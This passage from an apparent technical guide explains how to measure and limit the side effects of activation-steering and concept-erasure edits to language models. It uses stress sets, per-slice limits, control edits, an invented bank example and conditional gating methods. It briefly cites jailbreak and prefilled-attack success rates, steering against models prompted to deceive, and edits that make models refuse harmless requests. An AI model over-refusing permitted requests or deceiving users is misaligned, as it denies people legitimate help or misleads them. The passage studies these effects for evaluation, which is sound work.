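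These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. With all 67, the correlations fell to 0.16–0.30. The new method's advantage in predicting direction is also less clear, because raw cosine similarity got the direction right in 66–75% of its own strongest cases, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant on any model. The new method's main practical advantage is that it can be used on more pairs of behaviours, since it needs only a probe for the second behaviour, while cosine similarity needs a working steering vector for both.

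Ong and colleagues explain why the method predicts an effect's direction better than its size. Size depends mainly on the affected behaviour, because some behaviours shift easily under almost any edit. The affected behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variation in size, compared with 5–15% for the steered behaviour alone. Ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity to other edits therefore found more of the largest effects than the forecast did. When each approach named five behaviours per edit, 42–54% of those named by average sensitivity were among the largest effects, compared with 25–34% for the forecast. Whether a behaviour becomes stronger or weaker depends on the particular pair of steered and affected behaviours, which the forecast is designed to capture.

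The two approaches work well together. A tester can use published measurements on a similar model to identify behaviours that are generally sensitive, use the forecast to predict which way this edit will push them, and write inputs on which that change would do harm. In all three models, the dominant pattern was a shift between elaborate and terse answers. If the forecast predicts longer answers, the stress set should include requests for a single number or a strict format. If it predicts shorter answers, the set should include questions where leaving out a warning or a step would matter.

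The forecast cannot identify which inputs the edit will harm, because each predicted effect is an average over six kinds of prompt. A forecast of "no change in refusal" therefore does not rule out more refusals in one language or on one topic. Even the measured differences between kinds of prompt were hard to reproduce. On Gemma 3 4B, after Ong and colleagues subtracted the average effect for each pair of behaviours, the remaining differences had a correlation of only 0.28 with those in a second set of prompts.

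### Damage given the input, and how often the input occurs

A stress set estimates the damage on the kind of input it contains. Because the tester chose inputs likely to fail, its score would exaggerate the harm if read as an estimate for all use. To estimate damage across all use, the tester must weight the score by how often such inputs occur among real requests, as with any other slice. The ordinary test set covers the remaining requests.

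The overall effect of CAST's 26.3-point loss on the stress score for Llama 8B depends on how often users send requests like the benign neighbours. If one request in a thousand resembles them, the edit causes about 260 extra refusals per million requests, or 0.026 points, which a general-purpose service might accept. If the users are a computer-security team and 20% of their requests resemble them, the loss is 5.3 points.

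The tester can estimate how often a given kind of request occurs by labelling a random sample of real requests. If none of 3,000 requests is of that kind, its share is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Multiplying that limit by the stress result gives an upper estimate of the harm, so an edit with a bad stress result may still do little damage in practice.

The product is reliable only if both of its factors are. PatchBench-Local gives equal weight to prompts that share words with a harmful request and prompts that share its structure, but real users may send many more of one kind. The GPT-4o comparison also shows that the measured damage can differ by 10 points or more when a different model writes the prompts. The best remedy is to measure the change on real requests that resemble the stress items, and to keep the written items for kinds of input too rare to collect.

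The objection is stronger when a tester keeps rewriting inputs until the edit fails and then reports the failure rate. That rate depends on how long the tester kept trying, so multiplying it by how often such inputs occur in use does not give an estimate of harm. The inputs are still useful leads, but as with a slice chosen from the results, the tester should confirm the failures on new items written without running the edit.

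Multiplying by frequency also produces another average, with the same weakness as the original. The 260 extra refusals per million could be spread over all users or fall mostly on a few nurses and security researchers who ask such questions every day. A report should therefore give the damage on each kind of input and its estimated frequency separately, as well as their product.

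## Deciding whether an edit passes, and what to do when it fails

Once a tester has measured the damage on each kind of input, someone has to decide whether to deploy the edit. The standard is easy to bend at this point. A team that finds a 6-point loss in Turkish after a month of work on an edit can usually persuade itself that the loss is tolerable. Taking the steps in the following order makes that harder.

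1. *Set the limits.* Write down the largest acceptable loss on each slice, on the stress set and in the tail of the per-token changes, and the smallest acceptable effect on the target behaviour. Fix the edit's layer, token positions and strength at the same time.
2. *Measure the noise floor.* Run the unedited model twice and put both runs through the whole analysis, as if one of them came from the edited model.
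3. *Run a control edit.* Move the activations equally far in a random direction.
4. *Apply the checks.* Use the same edit for all of them.
5. *Confirm the worst finding on fresh items.* The worst of many slices tends to look worse than it is.
6. *Accept, restrict or reject.* Restricting an edit means switching it on only for kinds of request where it passed.

### Setting a limit for each slice

A limit should depend on how much a loss would harm the people in the slice. An operator might tolerate a 5-point loss on trivia but only 1 point on questions about medicines. The test also has to be large enough to check the limit. A slice passes if the whole 95% interval for its loss lies below the limit, and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval contains the limit, the tester needs more items. Asking only whether a loss is statistically significant would make small tests easier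 to pass, because very few losses are significant on 20 items.

Suppose that an edit does no systematic harm to a slice, but a share $f$ of its answers switch between right and wrong at random. To have an 80% chance of passing a limit of $T$, the slice needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 f}{T^2}$$

items. With $f = 0.1$, that is about 310 items for a 5-point limit, 870 for a 3-point limit and 7,800 for a 1-point limit.

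If an edit has to pass on every slice, the tester does not need to correct for multiple comparisons to avoid accepting a bad edit. An edit that breaks the limit on one slice can be accepted only if that slice passes by chance, which happens at most about 2.5% of the time. But each added slice gives a harmless edit another chance to fail. For a harmless edit to have an 80% chance of passing a 5-point limit on all of ten independent slices, each slice needs about 630 items.

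Avitan and colleagues used fixed limits to compare ways of erasing a concept. Their method, MANCE, erases it in many small steps and keeps each step within the directions in which nearby natural activations vary. If $Y$ is the accuracy with which a newly trained classifier recovers a control concept, the damage is

$$D_Y = \max(0,\; Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{edit}}).$$

They set limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points. For each method and limit, they report the step that erases the most within the limit. They also count the settings in which no step qualifies, so that a method doesn't look good merely because the hard cases were left out of its results.

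The choice of controls matters as much as the limit. One test erased 40 attributes of face photographs one at a time. With a 1-point limit, the best variant of MANCE in the test qualified on 39 attributes when the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the target, but on only 19 when they were the five most correlated. A tester should therefore choose controls close to the target behaviour, where damage is most likely.

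A limit on average control accuracy can miss large losses on particular attributes or groups of people. For the photographs, the control score is the mean over five attributes. If the other four didn't change, one attribute could lose 5 points under the 1-point limit and 50 points under the 10-point limit, and it could lose even more if the others improved. Each attribute's accuracy is also an average over all the faces, so it could hide a collapse in accuracy on older people, for example.

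Avitan and colleagues also appear to choose each method's best step using the same test data they report, so some steps can qualify by luck. On their language tests of 2,400 examples, the standard error of the measured loss would be about 0.65 points if 10% of the classifier's answers switched at random. A true loss of slightly more than 1 point could then easily appear as less than 1. An engineer who tunes an edit to just meet a limit should check it on data not used for tuning.

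### The noise floor and the control edit

Comparing two runs of the unedited model gives the noise floor, which is the flip rate, worst slice and tail of KL values that appear without any edit. If the noise floor already breaks one of the limits, the tester has to fix the analysis or enlarge the test before judging any edit. The floor can be high for a model that samples its answers, because it may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Averaging several answers per question lowers the floor.

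The control edit should act at the same layer and tokens as the real one and move each activation the same distance. For a steering vector, the control is a random vector of the same length. For directional ablation, ablating a random direction may barely change anything, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. A fairer control shifts each token's activation in a random direction by $|d^\top h|$, the distance that the real ablation moves it. Several random directions should be tested, since any one may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless.

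A comparison by Avitan and colleagues shows how hard it is to match the size of two edits. To test whether MANCE's restriction on directions helps, they also ran an unrestricted version with MANCE's average step coefficient, 29.31. MANCE multiplies this coefficient by the activation's component along the step, and uses a small coefficient where that component is large. If the unrestricted version multiplies the same component by the average coefficient, it moves some activations much further than MANCE does, and part of its extra damage could come from these larger steps. Its steps also follow the concept classifier's gradient, so it is not a random-direction control.

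The control result should not affect whether an edit passes, because a wrong answer is just as bad for the user whatever caused it. When an edit fails, the control result helps the engineer choose a remedy. If the control does as much harm as the real edit, the edit is probably too large. If only the real edit does harm, the engineer should look at its direction or at the inputs it acts on.

### A worked example

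The bank wants its assistant to stop recommending investments, so its engineers add a steering vector at every token. They test the edited assistant on 10,000 questions (4,240 in English and 640 in each of nine other languages) and on a stress set of 300 harmless questions that resemble requests for investment advice. All of the numbers in this example are invented. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets where they matter.

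| Check | Limit | Unedited model, rerun | Control edit | Real edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment requests declined | at least 90% | 8% | 9% | 94% |
| Change in mean accuracy | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 (−0.8 to +0.4) |
| Perplexity | at most 7.55 | 7.40 | 7.47 | 7.48 |
| Change on the worst slice | −5.0 | −0.6 (−1.6 to +0.3) | −1.9 (−4.1 to +0.3) | −10.0 (−12.8 to −7.2) |
| 99.9th percentile of KL per token, in nats | at most 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
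| Harmless stress questions answered | at least 95% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 82.0% |

Someone who looked only at mean accuracy and perplexity would accept this edit. It has the intended effect, the loss of accuracy is within noise, and perplexity rises by about 1%. The control edit has almost the same effect on both averages, so neither shows anything specific to the chosen direction.

The other three checks all fail. The worst slice is Portuguese, where 77 answers went from right to wrong and 13 went from wrong to right. A net gain of 44 correct answers in the other languages hides most of this net loss of 64. The KL limit of 0.5 nats is roughly the divergence when a 90/10 preference becomes 42/58, and a divergence of 2.6 nats is enough to turn 99/1 into about 7/93. Only one token in a thousand changes by at least 2.6 nats, so the effect on perplexity is tiny.

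The engineers then collect 640 new Portuguese questions. The change in accuracy on these is −8.1 points, with an interval from −10.9 to −5.4. The loss is somewhat smaller than first estimated, but the whole interval is still below the limit, so the edit fails again.

The engineers could switch the edit off for Portuguese. Suppose they first read the wrong answers and find that many of the questions contain *ações*, the Portuguese word for shares. It also means "actions", and many ordinary words end in it, such as *informações*. The Spanish and French words for shares also mean "actions", and the test included neither language, so Spanish and French speakers could still have the same problem. The assistant would also still not answer the 54 harmless stress questions that it stopped answering after the edit, most of which are in English. The engineers should reject this version.

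### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a later version answers all 300 stress questions. If its true failure rate were $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of $n = 300$ cases fails, the limit on the failure rate is about 1%, so a service that receives 100,000 such questions a day could still fail on as many as 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failures. With 300 cases, one failure raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

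The formula assumes independent cases. If the 300 questions consist of ten close variants of each of 30 originals, and the variants of a question always succeed or fail together, there are 30 independent cases and the limit is about 9.5%. The same limit applies to each language if the 300 questions cover ten languages equally, since each language has only 30 questions.

The tester must also recognise failures reliably. If a classifier misses one failure in seven, as the one in PatchBench did, the upper limit on the failure rate from 300 apparently clean cases is about 1.2%.

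No formula extends the result to kinds of input that were not tested. A test that finds no damage on short English questions is not evidence about long Korean conversations. A bound that covers all real use requires a random sample of real requests.

Repeated testing weakens the bound as well. An edit with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 cases without a failure. If a team tests ten such edits and keeps any that pass, it has about a 40% chance of keeping at least one. A team that repairs a rejected edit should therefore use the old stress set for development and write a new one for the final test.

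### A weaker edit or another layer

Reducing the edit's strength is the simplest remedy and works best when the control edit also does harm, but it weakens the effect on the target. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) reports this tradeoff for Llama 2 7B Chat, steered away from harmful answers. In the paper's hardest attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. Steering at a strength of 0.75 cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 74%, but lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 4.67. At 0.5, the score was 6.05, but the attack succeeded 86% of the time. The weaker edit therefore avoided about three quarters of the drop in MT-Bench score but lost two thirds of the protection.

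Moving an edit to a different point in the layer can reduce its side effects while keeping most of its benefit. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, tried the same steering method at several points inside the layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Steering the MLP outputs reduced the toxicity score from 18.5% to 1.2% but raised perplexity from 14.8 to 34.1. Steering the attention outputs reduced toxicity to 2.6% and raised perplexity only to 16.8. MMLU accuracy fell from 53.1% to 46.3% with MLP steering and to 48.9% with attention steering.

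The best layer to edit differs between models. In experiments by Herbster and colleagues, honesty steering worked best around layer 26 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen 3.6 27B. They also tried steering only the tokens that the model generated. With a fixed vector on Llama, this slightly improved coherence but lowered the honesty score from 75 to 38, not far above the 24 that the unsteered model scored when prompted to deceive. Moving an edit to a new layer or new tokens can harm different inputs, so the tester has to search again for inputs that the edit may damage.

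### Training the model to tolerate the edit

Stickland and colleagues proposed a more elaborate remedy, KL-then-steer, in 2024. They trained the model so that its outputs on ordinary requests would stay the same when they steered it. With $p$ for the original model, $p_\theta^v$ for the trained model under steering vector $v$, and $x$ for a request, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v,\,x}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta^v(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

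The vectors came from many concepts, such as crime and anger, and had random strengths. In some batches, the researchers applied no vector, so that the model would also keep its abilities without steering. The table compares the original model with the trained one.

| Strength | Jailbreaks that succeed (%), original / trained | Attacks with a written opening that succeed (%), original / trained | MT-Bench, original / trained |
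|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 / 20.4 | 92 / 90 | 6.53 / 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 19.3 / 17.7 | 86 / 88 | 6.05 / 6.43 |
| 0.75 | 17.6 / 17.6 | 74 / 74 | 4.67 / 5.17 |

At a strength of 0.75, training recovered 0.5 of the 1.86 points lost to steering, with the same protection against both attacks. At a strength of 0.5, it recovered most of the loss. The evidence comes from one older model and an 80-question quality test, so small differences could be noise.

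The training objective is a mean KL divergence, so training can make it small while the model's outputs on a rare kind of request still change a great deal. Stickland and colleagues explain that steering still works on jailbreaks because jailbreaks are unlike the general questions used in training. By the same reasoning, training may do little to protect harmless requests that are also unlike those questions. The method also changes the weights, so switching off the steering vector no longer restores the original model. The trained model therefore needs its own side-effect check with the steering strength set to zero.

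### Conditional edits

The same paper tested a simpler way to protect ordinary requests, steering only when a classifier labels the prompt unsafe. A linear classifier on the model's activations labeled 80% of the MT-Bench requests safe, so it would have steered one harmless request in five. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, labeled all 80 requests safe. By the formula for zero failures, its false-alarm rate on similar requests could still be as high as 3.7%.

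Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, makes the decision at each token and by degrees. If $t$ is a token's activation and $T(t)$ is the activation after ordinary steering, the new activation is

$$t' = (1 - g(t))\,t + g(t)\,T(t).$$

The gate $g(t)$ ranges from 0, where the token keeps its original activation, to 1, where it gets the full edit. At each layer, the gate is a logistic regression that separates examples of the unwanted behaviour from neutral examples. The main experiments used 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones.

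The researchers compared methods at the lowest toxicity each could reach without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU scores by more than 3%. Adding the gate to a steering vector on Qwen 2.5 1.5B reduced toxicity from 13.7% to 8.6% within those limits. But they measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, and neither Wikipedia nor MMLU contains much text that a toxicity gate is likely to mistake for abuse. A better test would include such text, for example a complaint that quotes an insult.

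A misfire can also do more damage with a gate than without one. DSAS usually works best with a higher overall strength, and a demonstration with text about bananas used twice the strength of the ungated edit. Where the gate is wrongly close to 1, the edit moves a token's activation about twice as far as it would without the gate. The gate is also trained on the average activation of each sentence but acts on single tokens, so its accuracy on sentences does not give its error rate in use. Even when the gate triggers correctly, the edit can spoil the answer. In the same demonstration, one gated edit kept bananas out of a story about a monkey, but the text changed subject to a numbered file.

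Herbster and colleagues proposed two edits with a hard threshold. Let $\hat{v}$ be the steering direction with length one, $\rho = \hat{v}^\top h$ the token's projection onto it, and $m$ the boundary between honest and dishonest responses. Both methods leave the token alone if $\rho \ge m$. Below the boundary, Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves every token to the same projection $s$:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v}, \qquad s = \mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+.$$

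Here $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections for honest responses. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves the token in proportion to its distance below the boundary:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, StMP places the token as far above the boundary as it was below. StMP barely moves a token that starts just below the boundary, but StTP moves it all the way to $s$.

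Conditional edits make a mean less informative because the change is zero wherever the condition is not met. If the edit triggers on a share $q$ of harmless inputs and changes accuracy on those by $\Delta_{\text{on}}$, the overall change is

$$\Delta = q\,\Delta_{\text{on}}.$$

If an edit triggers on a fraction $q = 0.5\%$ of inputs and lowers accuracy on them by 40 points, mean accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. Improving the condition that triggers the edit lowers $q$ and so raises the mean, but it doesn't help the people whose requests still trigger the edit. CAST fits this pattern, with tiny losses on MMLU and large losses on harmless requests that resemble the ones it targets.

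Misfires show up in the mean when they are common. StTP honesty steering, which is conditional, lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 16 points. An edit cannot change the answer to a question on which it never triggers, so it must have triggered on at least 16% of the questions. A fixed vector applied to every token lowered the score by about 13 points, so a condition alone does not make an edit safer than an unconditional one.

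Two design choices help explain this. Herbster and colleagues fitted the boundary using only honest and dishonest responses, so the fit did not determine which side neutral text would fall on. They also used $\alpha = 36$, which put the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. (The standard deviation is for averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens.) Every neutral token below the boundary therefore moved a long way. StMP used the same boundary and lost only about 3 points, presumably because most neutral tokens were close to the boundary. It also scored lower on honesty, with 62 compared with 77 for StTP.

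StMP's small average loss needs a separate check. At the chosen strength, $\alpha = 4$, the edit moves a token seven times as far above the boundary as it was below. The harmless inputs at most risk are therefore the few that start farthest into the dishonest side. A novelist's request for dialogue from a lying character might be one of them. MMLU has few questions like that, so an average over it could miss the damage.

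The condition also reduces the number of answers to grade, because the engineer can record when it triggers. Suppose the engineer runs 100,000 harmless requests and an edit with a hard threshold triggers on 400. Apart from numerical noise, the other 99,600 answers are unchanged, so grading 400 pairs of answers measures all of the damage in the sample. If 120 answers became worse, the engineer should report the damage as both 0.12% of all requests and 30% of triggered requests, along with the trigger rate for each slice. A soft gate such as DSAS is never exactly zero, so the engineer should rank requests by how far the edit moved their activations and grade them starting with the largest changes.

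If the edit triggers on too many harmless requests, the engineer can move the boundary until it triggers on, say, 1% of them, then measure how much of the target behaviour is lost. The 1% limit should hold within each slice, since an edit whose boundary was set using mostly English requests could still trigger on half of the harmless Korean ones.
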